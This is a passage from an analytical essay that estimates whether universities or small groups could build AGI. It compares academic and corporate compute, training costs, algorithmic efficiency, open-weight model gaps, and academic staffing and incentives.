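In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most universities also have a shared supercomputer, but *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts even the most powerful university-owned machines at a peak of roughly 0.1 to 10 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If those ratings use the high-precision arithmetic standard for supercomputers, a 10-petaflop machine is about as fast as 150 H100 GPUs.

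A few universities have far more. Stanford had about 300 GPUs in late 2024, as Kantrowitz reported in *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*. The University of Florida (2025) has since installed 504 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Harvard had 384 H100s in 2023, and its Kempner Institute now has 1,144 GPUs of several types, according to the institute's page on the *Kempner AI Cluster*.

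The University of Texas at Austin claims to have the most AI computing power in academia. UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) announced that the university had acquired more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, which brought its total to over 5,000. Many of them were for Horizon, a supercomputer funded by the National Science Foundation that researchers elsewhere will also use. The university reserved just over 1,000 for its own Center for Generative AI.

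Five thousand chips is a lot for a university but a tiny share of the world's supply. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if each of the Texas chips counted as three H100s, the university would have less than a thousandth of the total.

### How long would a training run take?

The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

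time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic developers use for training, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run cluster.

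Take a university with 300 such chips. Together they perform

300 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, that training run would take a little over five years. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times as much, so the run would take about 130 years at the same speed.

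The table repeats the calculation for machines of other sizes, always with chips as fast as an H100.

| Machine | Chips | GPT-4's training run | Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical academic's share | 4 | 400 years | 9,900 years |
| Stanford or Princeton in 2024 | 300 | 5 years | 130 years |
| Harvard's Kempner Institute | 1,144 | 17 months | 35 years |
| A large public supercomputer | 10,000 | 2 months | 4 years |
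| A large company cluster | 100,000 | 6 days | 5 months |

The fourth row is realistic. Klyman and colleagues describe a Swiss national machine that gives academics access to over 10,000 chips of this class. The 4,000 Blackwell chips in Texas can do about as much of this work as 10,000 H100s, because each is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100.

The Kempner Institute gives its cluster a theoretical peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would cut the GPT-4 run from the 17 months in the table to under 11. But that peak is nearly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ per chip, more than an H100 can manage in ordinary training. The figure probably assumes a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, which developers rarely use when they train large models. Some of the cluster's chips are also slower than H100s, so even 17 months is optimistic.

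To price the runs, suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. That is a plausible rate. Kantrowitz gives a purchase price of up to $40,000, and a chip that costs this much and runs without a break for four years works out at $1.14 an hour before electricity, cooling, networking and staff. At 40% utilisation, GPT-4's run takes about 14 million chip-hours and Grok 4's about 347 million. The bills come to

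- about $28 million for GPT-4's run, and
- about $690 million for Grok 4's.

The number of chips doesn't affect the total price, since a larger cluster finishes sooner. At $3 an hour, both costs would be 50% higher.

Being the first to build a model of a given size costs more than building a similar one later. Klyman and colleagues say that Google used almost $200 million worth of computing on Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023. A university that spends $28 million today gets newer chips, which do more operations per dollar, but the model it can build is only as large as those companies could build years ago.

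In an often-quoted remark from late 2024, Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford HAI, told Kantrowitz that all US universities combined "could not build a version of ChatGPT right now". This was probably too pessimistic about computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI developed into the model behind the first ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which Stanford's 300 GPUs could have supplied in about a month if they were all H100s. Wald's claim is more plausible if he meant the version of ChatGPT in use when he spoke, or if he was also thinking of engineers and data.

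In practice, no university can give its whole supercomputer to one project for long. Florida's has nearly 7,000 users. The roughly 1,000 Blackwell chips that Texas set aside for its AI centre would take almost eight months to complete GPT-4's training run, even if they ran nothing else.

The compute needed to match the newest models would also grow during the training run. Allen and Taufer estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. If that continued for the five years that 300 chips would need, it would double twelve times, and the newest competing models would have used about 4,000 times as much training compute as the finished model. Growth may well slow before then, but a group whose run takes years has no hope of being first. Grok 4 is also no longer new, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much more compute the latest models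 took, because several companies have stopped publishing the size of their models and datasets.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula covers one successful training run. Before starting it, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and fit scaling laws. Some of these experiments fail, and so do some large runs. Chips and connections also break during training, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that engineers often have to handle these failures by hand.

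The accounts Anthropic published before its first sale of shares to the public, or initial public offering (IPO), give an idea of how much all this adds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which is between eight and nine times the price of the Grok 4 run above.

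A university could spend less than Anthropic, which trains several models a year and whose engineers use Claude for everyday work. Anthropic doesn't publish how much it spent on final training runs, so we can't tell from these figures how much to spend on experiments for each dollar of final training. But a university that budgets only for the final run will spend all its money on experiments long before that run starts.

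Salaries and data add to the cost of computing. Klyman and colleagues put the pay of a research scientist at a company like Meta at $335,000 a year. At that rate, a team of 500 would cost about $170 million a year. A university could pay less if its staff were willing to stay. It would also have to collect and clean an enormous amount of text, and pay people to write examples and compare answers for the later stages of training.

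Running the finished model also costs money. A laboratory that only wants to show that general intelligence is possible can run the model for a handful of researchers, but making it useful to many people requires enough chips to serve them too, year after year. Serving paying customers alone cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in half a year.

### How companies pay for it

Much of the computing power is in data centres owned by four companies. In October 2026, they expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter, they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

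University departments spend far less. In a survey of American computing departments that award doctorates, used by Allen and Taufer, a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year, up from $28.5 million the year before. The four companies spend $45.5 million about every 33 minutes. Median spending on computing research at the leading research universities was $14.9 million, or $6.1 million in the mostly rural states that a special federal programme helps to compete for grants.

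The comparison exaggerates the gap in research because the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and many computers that serve ordinary customers. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use is a fairer measure. At the early 2026 rate, that spending was at least $11.9 billion a year, about 260 times the research spending of the 90th-percentile department. The department's money also has to cover salaries and every other branch of computing.

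A training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about three-fifths of that department's annual budget, or nearly twice the median department's. One the size of Grok 4's would cost fifteen years of that department's budget. The richest universities have endowments of tens of billions of dollars and could pay for one such run if they put it ahead of nearly everything else they do, but they could hardly pay for a bigger one every year.

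National grants wouldn't pay for much more. According to Klyman and colleagues, US agencies allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, while the AI industry worldwide invested over $340 billion. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the agencies did on academic AI research. Two training runs the size of Grok 4's would use up almost all of the $1.5 billion.

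Companies can afford these sums because a good model brings in money for the next one. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on computing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so investors had to cover the difference. Businesses then began paying a great deal for Claude, especially to write software. A year later, revenue had risen from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion, and Anthropic spent only 55% of it on computing, even though the bill had nearly quadrupled. Tom's Hardware estimates that after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, which it could spend on research and the next model.

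Growth like this also attracts more investment. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, and a private sale of shares brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Most of the money went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic needs it because it has to book computing capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will want. It had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

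This loop could also run in reverse. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, and its annualized revenue in October 2026 was $81 billion. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the chips, so it would still owe that money if customers left. There was a hint of trouble in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion but grew more slowly than before, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

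The companies that own the data centres are also under financial strain. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) argued that four of them, though very profitable, could no longer pay for their building from their own earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon were all spending more cash than they took in, and the four lost $900 billion in market value in a day after they published their third-quarter results. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude, while competing with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. So some of the money they invest comes back to them as apparent demand for their data centres.

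For now, though, investors are paying, and a university has nothing comparable. If it trains an excellent model, it gets papers, prestige and perhaps a better chance of its next grant. Allen and Taufer describe a small loop of this kind, in which universities with good equipment and staff to help write proposals win more grants, which pay for more equipment and staff. But even the winners have to keep applying, and the share of proposals the NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. A university could sell access to its model and look for investors, but it would then be turning part of itself into a company, much as OpenAI did when it needed more capital than donors would give.

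### Does discovery need so much computing?

These figures are all for building a leading model. Finding any idea that AGI still needs may take far less computing power and money. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and Klyman and colleagues say that Google spent less than $1,000 on computing to train its first Transformer in 2017. A university may already have enough chips to make another breakthrough of that kind, if AGI needs one.

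Studies of published papers give this view some support. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers about foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but the amount of computing did not depend strongly on whether the researchers worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conferences on language processing, argues that extra computing does not guarantee influence. Among the papers that reported their hardware, set-ups with 3 to 16 GPUs, which many universities can provide, became noticeably more common over time.

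But these studies can only include projects that somebody carried out. An academic with four GPUs will usually choose a question they can answer with them. The work may be very good, but the studies miss the projects the academic didn't attempt because they needed four thousand GPUs. Hardware reporting is also patchy. At ACL, one of the main conferences, only 40% of papers gave both the type and number of their GPUs.

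Besiroglu and colleagues found signs that academics do choose their subjects this way. Among the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, those whose abstracts mentioned computing more often had a smaller share of papers from purely academic teams. Academics also turned to studying models that companies had already trained. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Such work is useful for finding out what existing models can do, but it depends on companies continuing to release them.

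The Transformer's $1,000 price also supports the argument less than it seems to. It covers only the final training run and, like the figure for GPT-4, leaves out the cost of designs that were tried and rejected. That run produced a translator and didn't show what else the design could do. People learned that only after OpenAI and others had spent thousands of times as much on it.

The objection is right about coming up with an idea, but a group that wants to build AGI must also find out whether the idea still works in a much larger model. With 300 H100s, a university can test an idea at the scale of GPT-3 in about a month. Grok 4's training run was about 1,600 times larger than GPT-3's, and large improvements in a small model sometimes shrink or vanish in a bigger one. To test the idea at that scale, the university would have to find a much larger machine or persuade a company to try it,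 and the company might keep the results to itself.

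## Can a smaller group get there with less?

The university with 300 H100s could do much more with better methods. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing, and a few small companies have trained respectable models for amounts that a rich university could raise. So perhaps a clever group with a modest budget only needs to wait for better methods or invent them.

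Better methods make it much cheaper for a smaller group to catch up with the leading laboratories, but they help far less with building artificial general intelligence first, because the richest laboratories use them too.

### How fast do the methods improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and 300 chips can do what used to take 900. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

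The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor of roughly 3 each year (2^(12/8)). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, one of them a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

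Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so better methods were worth a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in compute. The answer depends heavily on *k*, though. One family of Meta's models gives 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

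MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. For each test score it considers, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, and the estimates for individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year.

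In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, who had worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that the result depended on two models whose developers had used compute wastefully. A rerun without them still gave 16 and 44, and he withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overestimates progress, partly because developers tune later models to the tests. Another reason was that many newer models reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. But his own forecast for one level of performance implied that the compute needed would fall thirteenfold in a year, so he too expected much more than a factor of 3.

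The three estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 covers pretraining up to 2023. Ho and colleagues looked at the most capable models and left out those that had learned from another model's output. MIRI's figure covers all of training and includes models that learned this way, which is often the cheapest way to catch up. A group that works alone should therefore expect something closer to 3 or 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

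A small group may not get even the lower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main improvements of the past decade by removing them from small models one at a time. Together, the tested improvements raised efficiency less than tenfold. The biggest gains seem to need scale. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains it could explain.

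If so, much of what looks like steady invention was a few good ideas becoming more valuable as rich laboratories used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from very small models to ones about a million times larger, so the 88% is shaky. It is still a reason not to apply a rate measured on large models to a university's small ones.

### How long is the wait?

Suppose a group has a thousandth of the leader's compute. For Grok 4's training run, that would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about seven weeks' work for 300 H100s. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year and the group never gets more compute, it can match today's frontier after

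*t* = ln 1000 / ln *r* years.

Meanwhile, the leader buys more chips. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models, a little below the rate Allen and Taufer give. The table shows what this growth implies and how long the group would wait if its own compute grew just as fast.

| Efficiency gain per year | Wait with fixed compute | Leader's training compute by then | Wait if the group's compute also grows 4.1 times a year |
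|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 7,100 times today's | 2.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 230 times today's | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 34 times today's | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 11 times today's | 1.3 years |

These waits are short compared with the time spent on Cyc or Soar. At any of these rates, a university that waited could build a model as good as today's best within one professor's career, and possibly within the length of one doctorate.

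By the time a smaller group matched today's frontier, the leader would have a better model. At 6 times a year, the leader would by then have 230 times as much compute as now, and it would also be using the improved methods. A group whose compute grew as fast as the leader's would still have only a thousandth as much. To grow that fast, at the lowest rate, it would need nearly 50 times its original compute by the end of its 2.8-year wait.

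The growth had not stopped by November 2026, though it may not last. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling.

### Three cheap models

The most famous low price for training a large model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" put the cost of V3, released in December 2024, at $5.576 million. That assumes 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments with designs and data. It also left out salaries. The $2 an hour is a rental price, and buying the 2,048 chips used might have cost around $80 million.

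The saving was still real. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and did at least as well on most tests, which implies that efficiency improved by at least 2.8 times a year. That is roughly what the most cautious of the three estimates would have predicted, even though the model shocked investors.

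DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by giving V3 further training, mostly reinforcement learning. It later put the cost of this training at $294,000, which is low only because V3 already existed. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 was 130 days behind the best proprietary models when it came out. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) rightly separate test scores from usefulness, though their claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work is surely too strong. They think open models released in the summer of 2026 could do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

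Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 staff, is a better example of a small group. Mint reports that Arcee trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, with a budget of roughly $20 million. That is about $12 per chip-hour, much more than chips normally cost to rent, so the budget presumably covered other things too. The company had first practised on a model with 4.5 billion parameters.

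A few universities could train a model like Trinity Large. The University of Texas at Austin has about twice as many Blackwell chips as Arcee used, though it shares many of them, and the $20 million cost is less than half of what a computing department at the 90th percentile spends on research in a year. Arcee showed that 30 people can train a large model from scratch, but Trinity Large trails the models of Anthropic and OpenAI on many leading benchmarks, so it is far from showing that a group that size can train a leading model.

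Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, claims to have trained a useful model for $1,472. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of one billion parameters, trained in 46 hours on 16 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. Before the model picks a token, it repeats a cycle in which a fast module revises its calculation three times and a slow module then updates once. Instead of using ordinary pretraining, Sapient trained the model only on questions with answers, and counted only its errors in the answers.

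Wang and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of compute, so readers can see which change had the largest effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Model (one billion parameters) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer that learns only the answers and can look at the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
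| HRM-Text, with the same training | 60.7% | 84.5% |

Llama 3.2, a model from Meta with three times as many parameters, scored 58.0% and 77.7% after about 160 times as much training compute. Most of the large efficiency gain in the table comes from how Sapient trained its model, and an ordinary Transformer trained the same way gets that part of the gain too.

The training data explain much of the rest. One of the main sources, FLAN, includes practice questions from several of the benchmarks, and the mathematics data include many problems modelled on the practice questions for GSM8K. Wang and colleagues checked for copies of the test questions and found signs of a small benefit on one benchmark. But even if a model has never seen the test questions, training on similar ones can raise its scores more than its general ability. Larger models also wrote many of the answers in the data, and the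 $1,472 does not include the cost of training those models.

None of the reported tests required the model to write a long program or carry out a task over several hours. It did worse than most of its rivals on a test of everyday common sense, and Sapient has not tried the design above one billion parameters. Guan Wang, who runs Sapient, told reporters that it was "not yet a plug-and-play ChatGPT replacement," according to The Indian Express. But HRM-Text does offer universities a cheap way to compare designs, since a department could repeat the whole experiment a hundred times for about $150,000.

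### Learning from somebody else's model

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. In its original form, the student model learns to copy the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is

−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *p*ᵢ is the student's. Ordinary text only shows which word came next. A teacher might give "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 3% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student learns something about all three from one example. If a company sells access to a model but hides the probabilities, a student can still train on its written answers.

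The savings from distillation can be very large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But Google had to train BERT first, and distillation can't give a student model an ability that no teacher has. A student may overtake its teacher after further training, but the group has to pay for that training and work out how to do it.

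The owner of the teacher model can also object to distillation. Many people believe that Chinese labs made much of their progress by distilling American models, though several deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and that companies now hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy.

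A group can avoid this problem by starting from an open-weight model, as thousands already do. It then pays only for the extra training and for running the finished model. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

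Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI of Beijing released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, lists 64 or more chips for serving it. Stanford could supply that many, but a professor with four GPUs could not run the model.

### How far behind are the open models?

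A small group can build on the best open-weight model, so it matters how far that model trails the leaders. Estimates of this gap use different measures. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla used data from METR, a research non-profit, on the length of tasks models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Barry tested only computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka takes an open model's score and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score.

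| Estimate by | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry (computer security) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 months for Amazon's Ergo |

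In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months if tighter rules on renting chips and the defences against distillation slow the Chinese laboratories down. The article does not name anyone who calculated this figure, and nobody appears to have measured it. The article also mentions a gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI found, which is probably Barry's figure and so applies only to computer security.

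A gap of that size may already exist on tests that developers cannot practise for. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks by Håvard Tveit Ihle, as summarised by the company blog Kimchi, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This account is second-hand, but practice on the public tests is a plausible explanation for the difference, and it would mean that catching up is slower than most of the table suggests. However, a gap measured in days also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

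These figures measure how soon a small group can download a strong model, which tells us little about how soon it could build one. Amazon, which made Ergo, is one of the biggest spenders on data centres, and Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the leading Chinese open models, are also well funded. If such companies stopped giving their weights away, a university's gap, now several months, would depend on what it could build with its own chips. They might well stop, since it is hard to make money from a model that anyone can run. Proprietary laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, so the frontier is further ahead than the table shows.

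For someone who only wants a useful AGI, waiting four to nine months for an open model to catch up hardly matters. If a company built an AGI and an open model then matched it, a university could run the open model and adapt it for its own work. The university would have a useful AGI, but it could hardly claim to have built one on purpose.

### Could a small group find something new?

To build general intelligence first, a smaller group would need to make a discovery. The discovery might cut the compute required by a factor of a thousand or so, or it might supply an ability that bigger models don't develop by themselves, such as the continual learning that Hassabis thinks may be missing.

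A thousandfold saving would let our university do the equivalent of Grok 4's training run on its 300 chips in about seven weeks. But once it had published the method, a company with 100,000 chips could repeat the run in three and a half hours. The company could then use the method for a run effectively a thousand times larger while the university was still seeking funding for its next project. If the method also worked better at scale, as the Transformer did, the company would gain even more from it than the university had.

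A university may also drop a useful idea after testing it on a small model and seeing no benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and suggests that some advances only help in large models.

A small group has a better chance of supplying a missing ability, because it could add the ability to an open-weight model instead of training everything from scratch. R1 shows that an extra stage of training can greatly improve a model's reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars. If a similarly inexpensive stage could add continual learning, a university might be the first to combine it with broad competence, using a base model only a few months behind the best. R1 is an imperfect precedent, though, because DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's o1 model that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning.

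The group could protect its lead for a while by keeping its method secret, but academics need to publish, and secrecy would not bring in the chips needed to exploit the method. More realistically, richer laboratories may be slow to copy the method because they don't believe in it. Google, for one, left it to OpenAI to show how far the Transformer could go. A small group with an unfashionable idea could be left alone for a year or two, but probably only until its results were good enough to convince others.

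## What people and what kind of organisation does it need?

One person can have an unfashionable idea, but turning it into a working system takes many people. Three people wrote the AlexNet paper in 2012, eight wrote the Transformer paper in 2017, and 31 wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020. OpenAI credited more than 200 people for GPT-4. Many of them did jobs that rarely lead to a famous paper, such as cleaning data or keeping thousands of chips running.

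Arcee trained a respectable large model with a staff of about 30. A big university employs more good computer scientists than that, but would find it much harder to keep 30 of them working on the same system for several years.

### Theses, grants and papers

The most valuable work a doctoral student could do on a large model might be to spend two years removing duplicate web pages from its training data. That would improve everybody's results but give the student little to put in a thesis.

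Students also leave just as they become good at the work. Suppose a project has 20 doctoral students who each stay for five years, spending the first year learning the system and the last writing a thesis. Each student gives the project three useful years, so the 20 students do the work of 12 permanent staff, and the project must replace four of them every year. Permanent engineers would help, but a professor can't offer permanent jobs on a three-year grant.

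Sam Work's master's dissertation at University College London (UCL), *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), describes what these pressures feel like, based on interviews with 12 machine-learning researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain. One said that a company steered their research less than a university had, contrary to what they, or at least outsiders, would have expected. In academia they had always needed the next paper, and then enough papers for the next funding application. An academic thought that having a company's research engineers would give them more time to read and think. Another researcher said that some work with very large datasets was possible only in industry, although others thought this advantage mattered less because they had to prove their results on public data anyway.

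Researchers on both sides gave freedom as the main reason for their choice. One had worked in a company laboratory where they had to ask the boss for everything, though the boss usually agreed. As a professor, they had far fewer resources but could decide how to use them. Many scientists would make that trade, but that freedom makes it hard for a university to build one enormous system, because a head of department can't order twenty professors to drop their own research and work on it.

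Twelve people who recommended one another for interview can't represent the whole field, and the interviews are ten years old. But their account of academic pressures fits the GCRI surveys, in which academic AGI projects often ended because a leader left for other work.

Another difficulty is that a small change to a big system is hard to publish, as Hanson said, but a company can reward someone for a repair that is never made public. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Its researchers still published, and Brockman expected conferences to accept an unusually high proportion of their papers, but he did not measure the laboratory's progress by them.

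There is a good case for academic research, but mostly for using it to do something other than build an artificial general intelligence. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked researchers, "Are academics screwed?" Five of the six who answered said no, and the sixth said it depended on the definition of an academic. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that universities suit long-term, open-ended research that would be hard to sell to a company manager. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam suggested that academics leave the engineering of very large models to industry and work on other problems. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon compared the situation to web search, which academics led until Google moved far ahead of their published work.

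None of them claimed that a university could build the largest systems. But if AGI needs a new idea, Wilson's point matters a great deal, because a company might refuse to pay for years of work that looks useless. He also warned that researchers often fail to use their freedom. He thought too many follow the same fashion because it brings quick recognition.

### Where the researchers went

Most of the scientists interviewed for Work's dissertation were not worried about companies hiring so many academics. Half of them pointed out that there were too few faculty posts for everyone anyway, and most expected the movement from universities to companies to reverse when companies lost interest in machine learning.

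The figures for the following years show no such reversal. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2011 and 42% to academia. In 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Universities were also training more AI PhDs by then, so the number who stayed fell much less than the percentage did. Only 7% of new AI faculty came from industry in 2022, down from 13% in 2019.

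Companies also recruited established academics. In 2016 the journal Nature estimated that DeepMind employed at least 144 researchers and had hired 65% of them (about 94) directly from academia, as Work reports. Many well-known professors kept a university post while they worked for a company. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Toronto and Google for years, and Yann LeCun did the same with New York University and Facebook. One interviewee thought such arrangements protected universities from losing people altogether. They keep these professors available to students, but the professors' most expensive experiments will probably run on the company's computers.

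Pay explains much of the movement. A doctoral student in the United States typically lives on $30,000 to $50,000 a year, while a research scientist at a company like Meta earns about $335,000. Non-profit laboratories have had to compete with such salaries. The New York Times reported in 2018 that OpenAI, while still a non-profit, had paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Top offers have since grown much larger. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington, about $250 million over four years. That is about $62.5 million a year, more than a computing department at the 90th percentile spends on all its research.

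Such offers are extremely rare, and researchers care about more than pay. In early 2018, Brockman wrote that higher pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost candidates to rivals. Sutskever had joined OpenAI despite higher offers elsewhere. So a non-profit with an exciting goal and a lot of computing power could attract excellent people for less than Google paid, though it still had to pay much more than a university would.

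A university that wanted to build AGI might do best with people at the start of their careers, as it does in other sciences. It could hire graduates who want to learn to train large models, and give them an unusually ambitious project. But as they became more skilled, companies would offer them more money to leave.

### Why DeepMind left the university

Demis Hassabis could have stayed in academia. He took a PhD in neuroscience at UCL and published influential work on memory and imagination. He met Shane Legg at UCL, and in 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company DeepMind, with offices across the road from the university.

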